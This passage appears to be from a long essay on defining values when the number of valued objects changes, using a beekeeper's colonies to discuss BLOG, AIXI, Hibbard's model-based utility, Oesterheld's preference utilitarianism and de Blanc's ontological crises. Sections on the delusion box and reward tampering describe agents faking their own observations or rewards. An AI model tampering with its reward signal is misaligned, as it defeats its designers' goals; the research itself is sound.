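If one bee had been dark and the other light, they could not have come from the same colony. The posterior would be 2/5 for two colonies and 3/5 for four, and the expected number would rise to 3.2. She would learn less from blurred photographs. In Milch's version of the problem, someone draws balls from an urn and gets the colour wrong one time in five. With this error rate, the probability that two bees that both look dark come from the same colony is about 0.66 instead of 0.74.

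The result matters for the keeper's values even though the photographs change nothing in the woods. Suppose she adds up the health scores of all colonies and expects a wild colony to score 5 whatever its colour. The wild colonies contribute 5 × 7/3, or about 11.7, to her expected total before she sees the photographs and 5 × 40/19, or about 10.5, after.

### From probabilities to values

BLOG only defines probabilities. Its statements declare types and functions, list guaranteed objects, define fixed functions, add objects and give them properties. None of them can specify that one world is better than another. Values for BLOG's worlds always have to be added to the model, as the keeper's sum was in the last paragraph.

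Letting values range over whatever objects exist is a small step formally. Russell defines a random variable as a function from possible worlds to a fixed range of values, and a value function has the same form. But the probabilities don't determine which value function to choose.

BLOG's notation is useful for writing the function down. Suppose Health(c) is a colony's score. Then #{Colony c} is the number of colonies, and #{Colony c : Health(c) < 4} is the number with a score below 4. The sentence "no colony is below 2" becomes

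!(exists Colony c Health(c) < 2),

where the exclamation mark means "not". The expression {Health(c) for Colony c} collects all the scores. Milch makes this collection a multiset, which keeps repeated elements. For the keeper's three colonies it contains 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. An ordinary set would contain only 6 and 3, and two equally healthy colonies would count as one.

Adding up the scores takes a little more work. In 2007, BLOG had no way to define functions on sets or multisets, so a modeller would have had to put the addition inside a distribution, which could take a multiset as input. In Milch's example, a conference accepts a paper with a probability that depends on the average intelligence of its authors. Similarly, a variable Total could equal the sum of the scores with probability 1.

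Here are some values that the keeper could write in this way, applied to her valley before and after the swarm and to a valley without bees:

| Value | 6, 6, 3 | 6, 4, 3, 5 | No colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Three times the average score | 15 | 13.5 | undefined |
| Total score of colonies without a parent | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Number of colonies | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| No colony is below 2 | true | true | true |

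All of these apply to any finite number of colonies (except the average, which needs at least one), and none names a colony. They also give the same result if we relabel the colonies. In the world with a probability of 1/48, the first colony was dark and the source of Monday's bee, and the second was light and the source of Friday's. If we swap the two colonies' numbers, we get another world with a probability of 1/48, in which the same things are true of the woods. A sentence or sum over all colonies has the same value in both worlds. With a fixed list, the keeper had to check each formula to see whether relabeling changed its result.

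The rule in the third row counts only the original colonies. It failed the relabelling test when the keeper used slots. Here it needs no extra variable, because the original colonies are those whose Parent is null.

But the keeper still has to choose between 18, 13.5 and 13. The language only ensures that whichever rule the keeper chooses also covers a fifth colony or a fiftieth.

A rule that covers every number of objects may still go wrong for some of them. In the last row, for example, a valley without bees satisfies "no colony is below 2". The same can happen with probabilities. *First-Order Probabilistic Languages* (Milch and Russell, 2007) describes a model in which 20% of researchers are brilliant, and brilliant researchers are more likely to get their papers accepted. Some languages express this by giving each combination of a researcher and a paper a weight, then multiplying the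 weights to get relative probabilities. Weights that are right for researchers with one paper might total 0.2 for "brilliant" and 0.8 for "not brilliant". For a researcher with two papers, multiplying twice gives 0.04 and 0.64, so the probability of being brilliant drops to about 0.06 before anyone knows whether either paper was accepted. In BLOG it would stay at 0.2, because the model first draws whether the researcher is brilliant and then, separately, what happens to each paper.

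If swarms continue forever, the number of colonies and their total score may both be undefined, because Milch makes any expression for an infinite set null. "No colony is below 2" is still true or false. An expected value can also be infinite when every world is finite. Suppose the number of colonies is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities sum to 1, but each of the infinitely many terms adds 1 to the expected number of colonies, so the expected number is infinite. The theorem guarantees a distribution over worlds, but not that a value has a finite average under that distribution.

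### Types chosen in advance

The total over all colonies includes every colony but nothing else, so a new kind of object raises the same problem that the fourth colony did. Suppose the keeper finds bumblebee nests in a hedge and decides that they matter too. Her model has no type for nests. In BLOG, every object in every possible world is either a guaranteed object or the result of a number statement, and her number statements only produce colonies.

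Milch and Russell recognise this limitation and describe inventing new types as an open problem. They give the example of a program that reads lists of references and repeatedly finds the same strings after paper titles. It would be useful if the program could invent the concept of a conference to explain them. The simplest existing method groups similar objects into clusters and treats each cluster as an object of a new type, but researchers decide beforehand what role the new type plays in the model. Russell wrote in 2015 that little was known about how to make learning new predicates and functions computationally feasible.

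A modeller can reduce the problem by choosing broader types. If the keeper had started with a type Animal Group and a function giving each group's kind, her model would have included nests, and she could have written a sum over every group of animals whose members can suffer. But she would still need a function for the ability to suffer. She would also have to decide whether a nest with a score of 6 counts for as much as a colony with a score of 6, a question that didn't arise when she summed only over colonies.

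How serious this is depends on the case. Someone who cares about people not yet born can't list them, but he has the concept of a person, so he can write a sum over all persons. He needs to foresee only one kind of object, whereas a fixed list would need a slot for each person. This doesn't help if he is unsure which kinds of thing matter, or if the kind turns out to be badly defined. The keeper would have the second problem while two colonies are chewing through a sheet of newspaper, because a BLOG world always contains a definite number of colonies.

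### Expressive power or convenience

A defender of fixed lists can reply that BLOG uses a list too. Milch and Russell (2006) explain in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* that the values of the basic variables completely specify a possible world. So anything that depends on the world, including how good that world is, also depends on a list of ordinary variables.

The translation is easy for the wild colonies. The keeper makes four slots, each with an existence marker and a colour, and adds a variable for each photo that records which slot the bee came from. She gets the same posterior of 8/19, 6/19 and 5/19. A fixed list can represent the same worlds, probabilities and values as BLOG if there is any upper limit on the number of colonies. Without a limit the list becomes infinite, which Ibeling and Icard's models allow.

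In the bounded case, then, the difference is one of convenience, though it can be considerable. Milch and Russell point out that a modeller who uses existence markers must make sure that missing objects never influence anything. In the version with four slots, the rule for a photo's source has to depend on all four markers, or it may pick a colony that doesn't exist. BLOG's Uniform({Colony c}) picks only from colonies that exist, and a function of a non-existent colony is null. Descriptions that range over objects can also be much shorter. According to Russell, the rules of chess take about one page in a logic with "for all" and "there exists", and about 100,000 pages in a logic that has only fixed yes-or-no variables.

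The difference is greater when the number of colonies has no upper limit. A language without "some" or "all", such as Ibeling and Icard's, has no finite sentence that means "no colony is below 2" for every possible number of colonies. A program could check each slot with a loop, but the loop would then serve the same purpose as the word "all". So the infinite list contains enough information to determine the value, but stating the value requires "all" or an equivalent, which BLOG has and the bare list lacks.

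In another respect, the fixed list is more expressive than BLOG. It allows a value function that counts slot 77 double, which BLOG cannot express because the colonies that a number statement adds have no names. Milch similarly requires the probability distributions in a model to treat unnamed objects interchangeably. The keeper can still give a colony extra weight by describing it, for example as the colony in the old oak, or by declaring it a guaranteed object with its own name. A guaranteed object exists in every possible world, so she would need another function to record whether the colony was still alive.

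## The view that values should not count objects

Fixed lists and BLOG both require a definite number of colonies in every possible world, even while the keeper is uniting two of them. On a third view, the value function should not depend on that number. It could instead depend on what an observer perceives, on a physical total such as the mass of bees, or on every region of the world, weighted by how fully it qualifies as a bearer of value.

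### Values on percepts

A percept is what an agent receives from its surroundings at one moment. Suppose the keeper builds a machine to look after her bees, installs scales in the apiary and makes the machine's value function the sum of their readings. The colonies may swarm, merge or die, but the list of scales stays the same.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, works in a similar way, though no real machine could run it exactly because it is not computable. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept that includes a reward, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. De Blanc (2018), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that this avoids a problem other agents face when they adopt a new model of the world in which their old goal no longer makes sense. The possible sequences of percepts are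 the same whichever model AIXI adopts.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of value functions, which give a number to each history of actions and percepts. A question about existence remains, because some of the agent's hypotheses predict percepts only up to a certain point. One can interpret this as a chance that the agent dies. In one example, action 1 is safe and earns a reward of 1, while action 2 earns 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. This calculation adds nothing for the time after the interaction ends, just as the keeper's first formula gave a dead colony a score of 0. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to interpret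 the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

De Blanc would rather translate the agent's goal into its new model than define its values over percepts. The people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. The keeper's machine, for example, could put stones on the scales.

### The delusion box

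Ring and Orseau formalized this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's inputs and can replace any observation with another. The agent programs the box as part of its action.

Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the highest possible reward is 1. If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect at least p. If it doesn't, it can expect at most pr + (1 − p), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box always pays the full reward. Using the box is therefore better once

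p > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.75, the agent will use the box once it is more than 80% sure there is one. It can become that sure by exploring.

Ring and Orseau make similar arguments about an agent that pursues a goal defined in terms of its observations and one that tries to predict its observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because false observations teach it nothing about the world outside. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded according to how many diamonds it appears to have collected, and that can feed its reward function fake observations of diamonds.

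### Hibbard's alternative

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, but he takes the problem seriously. His solution starts from an observation about people. He can't see or hear his dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because of this belief rather than anything he perceives.

An agent could do the same in two steps. It first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for simpler models. It then computes

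u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · w(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states, P(z | h, q) is its probability, and w(h, z) is the utility if the hidden states really were z. The sum runs over all z.

In Hibbard's first example, the world has three yes-or-no variables that follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of them, and its utility is 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can overwrite what it sees, but it would then miss the slips and guess the third variable less accurately, so it leaves its observations alone. In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can see. Its average utility is 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it blinds itself.

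These are examples rather than a general proof, and they depend on the world being partly random. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world has no further need to observe it, so its utility gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate.

The harder problem is how w can refer to anything. The designer writes the value function before the agent has learned its model, so she can't name the model's variables. Hibbard proposes that she write specifications, which may include text, images or sounds, and that the agent match them to structures in whatever model it learns. In the first example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits.

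Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist and explicitly leaves out how they work. He acknowledges that a specification may match several variables in the model. It may also match none, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

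For the keeper's machine, "a colony in the valley" may match three structures in May and four in June, or none if the model tracks only individual bees. If it matches four, the specification doesn't determine how to combine their scores. Hibbard's proposal gives the machine a reason to keep looking at the bees, but it brings back the choice between 18, 13.5 and 13.

### Physical totals

The total mass of living bees in the valley doesn't depend on how one divides them into colonies. It doesn't change at the moment colony 2 swarms, or at any stage while the keeper unites colonies 1 and 3, although her sum of health scores may drop by 3 points during the union. One still needs to decide what counts as a living bee, but misclassifying a gram of bees changes the total by only a gram.

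Governments already record some animals without counting them. Mood and Brooke (2024) write in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* that official statistics give wild fish catches in tonnes but count farmed mammals and birds individually. The average catch from 2000 to 2019 was 77 million tonnes a year, which they estimate was between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion fish, or 35 to 70 grams per fish. Anchoveta, a small species, made up 28% of the number. If boats switched from anchoveta to larger fish, far fewer fish could die while the tonnage stayed the same, so the tonnage alone would not show a change that matters to someone who cares about each fish.

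Bee colonies pose a different problem, because a colony's prospects depend on its size. According to *How stressors disrupt honey bee biological traits and overwintering mechanisms*, to survive the winter a colony needs at least 4,000 to 5,000 bees and an autumn weight of at least 20 kg, not counting the hive's wooden parts. These figures depend on the climate, the hive and the bees' genetic origin. Small colonies eat more per bee and lose a larger share of their bees, perhaps because each bee has to work harder to keep the colony warm.

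One valley might have a single colony of 6,000 bees weighing 24 kg, while another has two colonies of 3,000 bees weighing 12 kg each. The totals are the same, but the single colony meets both thresholds and the two small ones meet neither. Field data also suggest that the size of each colony matters. *Simulating Honey Bee Large‐Scale Colony Feeding Studies Using the BEEHAVE Model* combined seven studies and found that colonies with fewer than 4,000 adult bees and less than 2 kg of honey in October were the most likely to die over the winter.

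A defender of totals can reply that the difference will show up in spring. If the keeper values the mass of bees over the next ten years rather than today's mass, the valley with the strong colony gets a higher expected value. Her causal model has to distinguish colonies to make this forecast, but her value function still depends only on total mass.

This reply works if she cares about colonies only because of the bees they will produce, but not if she thinks a flourishing colony is good in itself. Suppose she feeds and heats the two weak colonies so that their combined mass equals that of the strong colony at every moment. Then every function of total mass over time gives the two valleys the same value. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, makes a similar objection to summing particles or kinetic energy, which he calls a "trivial" way to avoid dividing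 the world into individuals. He finds it hard to see why such totals would matter ethically, and suspects that any theory of welfare has to take individual systems into account.

### Scoring every structure

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, keeps the individual systems but doesn't decide which of them count. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. Formal versions usually start with a list of agents and their utility functions. Oesterheld objects that the physical world comes with no such list, and he tries to derive it from the physics.

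He uses a cellular automaton, a simple model of physics in which the world consists of cells, each in one of finitely many states. A fixed rule determines the world's next state from its current one. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states, such as a brain, a brain and half a table, or a handful of unconnected cells.

To find out what a structure s at time step i might want, Oesterheld asks what someone would have been trying to achieve by choosing it. Bayes' theorem gives

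P(u | s@i) = P(s@i | u) · P(u) / P(s@i).

Here u is a utility function on possible histories of the world, and "s@i" means that structure s exists at step i. P(s@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent that wanted to maximise u would choose s at that step. P(u) is the prior probability of u, which is higher for simpler functions, and P(s@i) is the overall probability of s.

For example, take a region of ten cells with two states each, which can hold 2¹⁰ = 1,024 structures. Suppose there are only two candidate utility functions: "keep this region warm", with a prior of 0.1, and a constant function, with a prior of 0.9, which gives every history the same number. Someone who didn't care what happened would choose each structure with a probability of 1/1,024. Suppose someone who wanted warmth would choose a certain heater with a probability of 0.1. The probability that the heater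 "wants" warmth is then

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.92.

The same calculation gives about 0.001 for a random clump of cells that someone who wanted warmth would choose only once in 100,000 times. Almost all of the clump's probability goes to the constant function.

The value of a history h is then

v(h) = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s@i) · u(h).

The first sum runs over all time steps i, the second over all structures s present at step i, and the third over all possible utility functions u. The term u(h) is how good the whole history is according to u, and P(u | s@i) is the weight that s gives to u.

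Nobody has to count the beings that exist, because the second sum includes everything. This includes rocks and random clumps, but Oesterheld expects them to have only constant utility functions, which he considers irrelevant to decisions. A new being is a new pattern in cells that already existed. In that sense the theory also relies on a fixed list, but of cells rather than bearers of value.

The formula leaves several choices open, including the level of the constant function. Suppose a heater replaces the random clump, and the history satisfies the heater's goal to degree 0.6. If the constant is 0, the region's contribution rises from about 0 to 0.55. If the constant is 0.8, it falls from about 0.8 to 0.62. The constant therefore sets how satisfied a new being must be for its creation to count as an improvement. The scale of each utility function also matters, since u and 2u represent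 the same preferences but 2u counts double in the sum. Oesterheld acknowledges this problem and sets it aside. Duration affects the sum too, because a structure that lasts a thousand steps enters it a thousand times.

### Overlapping candidates

A further problem with the second sum is that each being is part of many larger structures. Tomasik gives the example of his body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead. A universe of N atoms contains 2^N combinations of atoms, and a sum over all systems includes every one.

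In Oesterheld's formula, this can change which beings matter most. Suppose the world has 100 cells. The ten-cell heater is part of 2⁹⁰ structures, one for each way of including or leaving out the other 90 cells. If those cells have nothing to do with warmth, adding them makes the structure less probable by the same factor under both utility functions, so the probability of 0.92 doesn't change. The formula therefore counts the heater's goal 2⁹⁰ times at each step. A being that needs 20 cells is part of only 2⁸⁰ structures, so its goal counts 1/1,024 as much. With infinitely many cells, one heater would be part of infinitely many structures at a single step.

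Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula. He also notes that the sums may diverge or depend on the order of their terms. He suggests comparing two histories by summing the differences between their terms, which can help with infinite totals. But this method doesn't remove the duplicates, because each difference also appears once for every larger structure.

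One could count only the smallest structure that qualifies, as Tomasik suggests, or give much less weight to structures that include irrelevant air. The first option needs a rule for which structures qualify and which are duplicates, which means counting objects again. The second needs weights that shrink fast enough to offset the huge number of combinations. This is difficult if, as Tomasik holds in notes that Open Philanthropy (2016) published, every system fits every concept to some nonzero degree. The notes contrast this with the view that an electron is not furniture even to a tiny degree. That view allows weights of exactly zero, but then someone has to decide which structures get zero. For now, Tomasik still picks out the most salient individuals at each level of organisation and adds them up, an approach he calls "hacky".

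### Values that need no count

Some values can be expressed fully without counting objects. The clearest examples depend on quantities whose total is the same however one divides the world, such as the mass of bees, the honey in the valley or the carbon in a forest. Values can also depend on ratios of such quantities, such as the share of the bees' mass that is infected with a virus. Pain would qualify if its badness depended only on how much of it there was, and not on how many minds felt it or how it was distributed among them.

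Values defined over percepts leave out nothing that matters if the experience itself is the goal. If the keeper only wants to hear humming on summer evenings, a good recording would satisfy her, and a delusion box would not deceive her about anything she cares about.

But a value needs boundaries between individuals if it uses an average per individual, sets a minimum for the worst off, aims for equality between individuals or involves loyalty to a particular one. A sum also needs them if each individual's score depends on how its parts work together. A colony's health is such a score, since 6,000 bees may survive the winter as one colony but die if split into two. All three of the keeper's rules for the valley after the swarm use colony health, so she could avoid counting colonies only by valuing something else.

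## The view that values should be translated when the model changes

Suppose the keeper assigns value to colonies, and then adopts a biologist's model that tracks the age, infections and nighttime location of every bee in the valley. The new model predicts swarms and winter losses better than her old one, but it doesn't represent colonies, so it has no variable for the health of colony 2. On the fourth view, she should work out which states of the new model correspond to which states of the old one, and use that correspondence to translate her values.

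A swarm is different from a change of model. A BLOG model of the valley includes worlds with four colonies from the start, so the keeper doesn't need a new model when a swarm creates a fourth. If her model is a fixed list of exactly three health scores, however, she has to replace it as soon as a fourth colony appears. The swarm then looks like a change of model, and translating her values seems to solve the problems raised by both.

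An agent's ontology is the model it uses to predict and evaluate what happens. When the agent adopts a new ontology, its goal may no longer be well-defined, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on the movement of atoms, but if it learns quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such crises as cases where the objects we value turn out to be missing from better models of the world.

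### Matching the states of two models

De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. For each action x, a model with n states has an n × n matrix Tˣ that gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The actions and the possible observations stay the same when the model changes.

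Let U be the utility function on the old states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all old states o. The map runs from new to old because every new state needs a utility.

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states. If the models are nearly the same apart from labels, φ should be nearly one-to-one. To find such a map, he adds a second map ψ, from old states to new ones, and asks how well each model can substitute for the other. For example, one can predict the effect of an action x in the new model by using φ to translate the current state into the old model, applying x there, and using ψ to translate the result back.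 This combined operation, ψT₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ, where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the effects of x in the old and new models.

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation. If P gives one outcome for certain, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that Q gives to that outcome. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise the sum of four terms:

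- Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ), for predicting the new model's transitions with the old model
- D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ), for predicting the new model's observations with the old model
- Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ), for predicting the old model's transitions with the new model
- D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ), for predicting the old model's observations with the new model

Each divergence is a sum over the columns of the matrices, so every starting state contributes to it. The criterion doesn't include utility, which is used only after the maps have been chosen.

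### A corridor with a fifth square

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for square 4 and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

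He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and makes small improvements until none is left. This can stop short of the best maps, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table shows this result and the translation of another goal, in which each old square is worth its own number.

| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if only the right end matters | Utility if squares are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 |
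|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent should therefore walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as de Blanc thinks it intuitively should.

The match is far from perfect, even for this small change. Suppose the agent is on new square 3 and steps right, which always takes it to square 4. Translated to the old model, it starts on square 2 or 3 and moves to 3 or 4. Translating the result back puts it on new square 4 with a probability of only 0.36, which adds −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02 to the total being minimised. Translating a state to the old model and back also loses information. New square 2 returns to itself with a probability of 0.715, but new square 3 with a probability of only 0.276. De Blanc describes the round trip as close to leaving every state unchanged, which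 seems too strong for square 3.

The example also involves a choice that is easy to miss. Square 4 was both the right end of the old corridor and the square three steps from its left end, but in the new corridor these are different squares. De Blanc's criterion selects the right end because there is a wall there and the agent can see it. If the designer wanted the agent under a lamp three steps from the left end, this translation sends it to the wrong square. De Blanc mentions one step from the right end as another possible answer, though he finds it less plausible.

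### Jumps in the translated values

A translated utility function can be well-defined and still have an odd shape. Suppose the keeper's old instrument gives whole health scores, and she replaces it with one that also shows a decimal. An obvious map from new scores to old ones drops the decimal. Scores from 4.0 to 4.9 then become 4 and 5.0 becomes 5, so improving a colony from 4.0 to 4.9 adds no value, but improving it from 4.9 to 5.0 adds a whole point. The keeper would surely prefer the value to rise smoothly.

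De Blanc's maps can avoid such jumps because they use probabilities. If a score of 4.5 corresponds to 4 or 5 with equal probability, its utility is 4.5, just as the middle square of the corridor gets 2.5. But the criterion doesn't require smooth values, so a map that predicts well may still produce jumps.

One repair is to start with a prior distribution over all utility functions on the new states, then choose the most probable function that keeps the old values on average. For the scores from 4.0 to 4.9, the new utilities must average 4. Both the staircase and the straight line U′(y) = y − 0.45 meet this condition, but a prior that favours smooth functions would select the line. The prior could also favour functions that a short program can compute, or that respect symmetries of the model, for example by treating all colonies alike.

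The difficult step is then choosing the prior, which has to express preferences about how one's own preferences should extend to new cases. Those preferences can matter more than the old utility function. Suppose the keeper would rather have 10 kg of honey for certain than a coin toss for 20 kg or nothing. This doesn't determine whether she should be equally cautious with wax if she starts to value that too.

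Symmetry doesn't help us choose between the sum and the average for the swarm, because it only repeats the relabelling test, which both pass. Smoothness, if it means that a single event shouldn't change the value much, favours different rules in different cases. It favours the average when colony 2 swarms, because three times the average falls by 1.5 while the sum rises by 3. But if a colony with a score of 1 arrives from the next valley, smoothness favours the sum, which rises by 1 while three times the average falls by 3. Neither result is a reason to think the new colony good or bad.

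Searching for φ may also be unnecessary, because the evidence that leads someone to adopt a new model often shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, changed which velocities are possible but also gave physicists a rule for combining them. If the biologist derived the bee model from studies of hives, she can probably tell the keeper which arrangements of bees her old scores described.

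### Keeping old values while adding new concepts

Sometimes the new model contains everything in the old one and more. One can then require that the extended value function agree with the old one wherever both apply. If the value function assigns values to an agent's concepts, represented as nodes in a network, adding a node should not change the values of existing nodes. On this approach, the agent also uses its current values to judge a proposed change of concepts, and accepts it only if choices that were best before remain best when described in the old terms.

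The requirement works well for new concepts that matter only as causes. Suppose the keeper adds a variable for the number of parasitic mites in each hive. If she cares about mites only because they weaken colonies, her sum of health scores needs no new term. The larger model improves her predictions, and she can still evaluate the predicted outcomes with the old value function.

A new bearer of value is another matter. Suppose she adds a score h₄ for the new colony and considers the functions

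v(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + k · h₄,

where h₄ is 0 if there is no fourth colony. For every k, this agrees with her old function on every valley with three colonies. After the swarm, the value is 13 + 5k. That is 18 if k = 1 and 13 if k = 0. If k = −1, it is 8, and the new colony counts as a harm. All of these functions keep the old values, so the requirement cannot rule out any of them.

Economists have found the same limit in a theory of growing awareness. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study people who discover outcomes they had not conceived of. One of their examples is syphilis, which they describe as a new possible consequence of sex for Europeans after Columbus's voyages. In their model, a state specifies which consequence each available action would have. Two actions and two consequences give 2² = 4 states, and adding a third consequence raises this to 3²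 = 9.

Karni and Vierø link a person's choices before and after the discovery with an axiom called invariant risk preferences, under which her ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which actions she is considering. If two lotteries involve only the old consequences, she still prefers the one she preferred before. The old states also keep their relative probabilities. If two old states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the new states together receive 0.1, the old ones drop to 0.54 and 0.36, and the first remains 1.5 times as likely as the second. But her earlier rankings covered only the old consequences, so they cannot determine how good or bad the new one is.

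A later paper by Karni and Vierø (2016) models people who expect such surprises. It represents how likely they think they are to discover an unknown consequence, and assigns a utility to consequences they cannot yet imagine, which may not exist. This could help the keeper decide how cautious to be before anything unexpected turns up, but she would still have to evaluate the discovery once she knew what it was.

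### What counts as a diamond

Small examples such as the corridor may be misleading about where the difficulty lies. Suppose an agent has learned to make diamonds from examples in which all the carbon was carbon-12, the most common form. Carbon-12 in the shape of a diamond was good, and everything else was bad. The agent then finds carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 or like any other element, and both rules fit all its examples. A formula that picks one of them must add an assumption that the examples don't contain.

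More detail about the goal can make the question easier. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, carbon-13 will do as long as it looks right and lasts. If the agent also values purity, it may have a reason to exclude carbon-13. Its designers may also have views on how its goals should extend to new cases. A toy example leaves out this information to keep the mathematics simple, but someone would need it to answer the question. The corridor example seems easy partly because readers supply their own idea of why someone would want to stand at the right end, though the omission doesn't make de Blanc's calculation wrong.

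*Ontology identification* uses a similar goal to show what can happen if an agent doesn't translate its values. The agent has unlimited computing power but considers only universes made of classical atoms, and it wants as many carbon atoms as possible bonded to four other carbon atoms. It is built in a universe like ours, where experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. The simplest explanation it can represent is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. So it tries to make more diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer and ignores the diamonds its builders wanted.

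When an agent's new model describes atoms in terms of protons and neutrons, people would expect the agent to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. But this definition also includes carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than carbon-12. *Ontology identification* compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we describe people in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, chimpanzees have some of the relevant ones but not others. A new definition of "person" may settle how much chimpanzees matter, even if its author was only trying to describe humans more precisely. An unsure agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in the new model, and its old definition of a programmer may depend on its old concept of an atom.

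*Technical model refinement formalism* offers a way to detect such cases. It describes a model by its features, the environments to which it applies, and the probabilities it gives. A refined model comes with a map q from some or all of its environments to those of the old model. Where q is defined, the new reward for an environment e must equal the old reward for q(e). Elsewhere, one looks for a simple or natural extension of the old reward. If there isn't exactly one such extension, the refinement "splinters" the reward function.

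By this definition, a model with room for a fourth colony splinters the keeper's value function, because the map covers valleys with three colonies and both the sum and three times the average extend naturally to four. The definition doesn't determine which extension to use, and the user must specify what counts as "natural". It does distinguish cases where translation is enough from cases that require a further decision, and an agent could respond to splintering by asking for guidance or acting more cautiously.

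### When the old concepts survive

Translating a value requires some assurance that the new model contains the concept the value refers to. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is guaranteed. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about a pair of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that the observations are independent once the variable is known. The first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if either observation alone is also enough to determine the first agent's variable.

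The "only if" part has a short proof. The second agent could use the first observation as its hidden variable, because once that observation is known, no connection between the two observations is left to explain. The first agent's variable must therefore be a function of the first observation and, by the same argument, also a function of the second. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately. One of their examples is two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. Either part is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, their detailed states are independent.

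Suppose the walker's two photographs show bees from the same colony. If the photographs have nothing in common except the colony's colour, that colour meets both conditions. Any other adequate explanation of the photographs must contain it in some form. A complete description of the wild colonies in the woods would also explain two photographs taken there, but nobody could tell from either photograph how many colonies there are. Another observer could agree about the photographs and use a model without this number.

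The theorem requires the agents to agree on the observations in question, though they may disagree about others. A new model usually replaces an old one because it predicts something better, so the keeper could apply the theorem only where the two models still agree. Even then, it guarantees only that she can translate a concept such as a colony's colour, not that she should value another colony.

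### The bees again

Translation helps with the colonies the keeper knows. Many arrangements of bees correspond to a health score of 6, and a map from the biologist's model to the keeper's scores preserves her judgement that a colony is better off at 6 than at 3. Translation can also handle two colonies that are merging as they chew through a sheet of newspaper. The valley was worth 15 with colonies 1 and 3 counted as two, and 12 with them counted as one. If the map assigns a probability of 0.7 to "two colonies" at some stage, the translated value is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 12 = 14.1. The value can change gradually, so she doesn't need to choose a moment when two colonies become one.

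The fourth colony is different because the old model has no state with four colonies. De Blanc's map must still send the valley after the swarm, with scores of 6, 4, 3 and 5, to states with three. Here are three ways to do it:

| What the map does | Corresponding old scores | Translated value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the new colony | 6, 4, 3 | 13 |
| Leaves out one of the four at random | four possibilities, equally likely | 13.5 |
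| Merges the new colony with its parent | 6, 9, 3 | 18 |

The keeper's three candidate rules gave these same values, so choosing a map determines what the new colony is worth, even if nobody intended it to.

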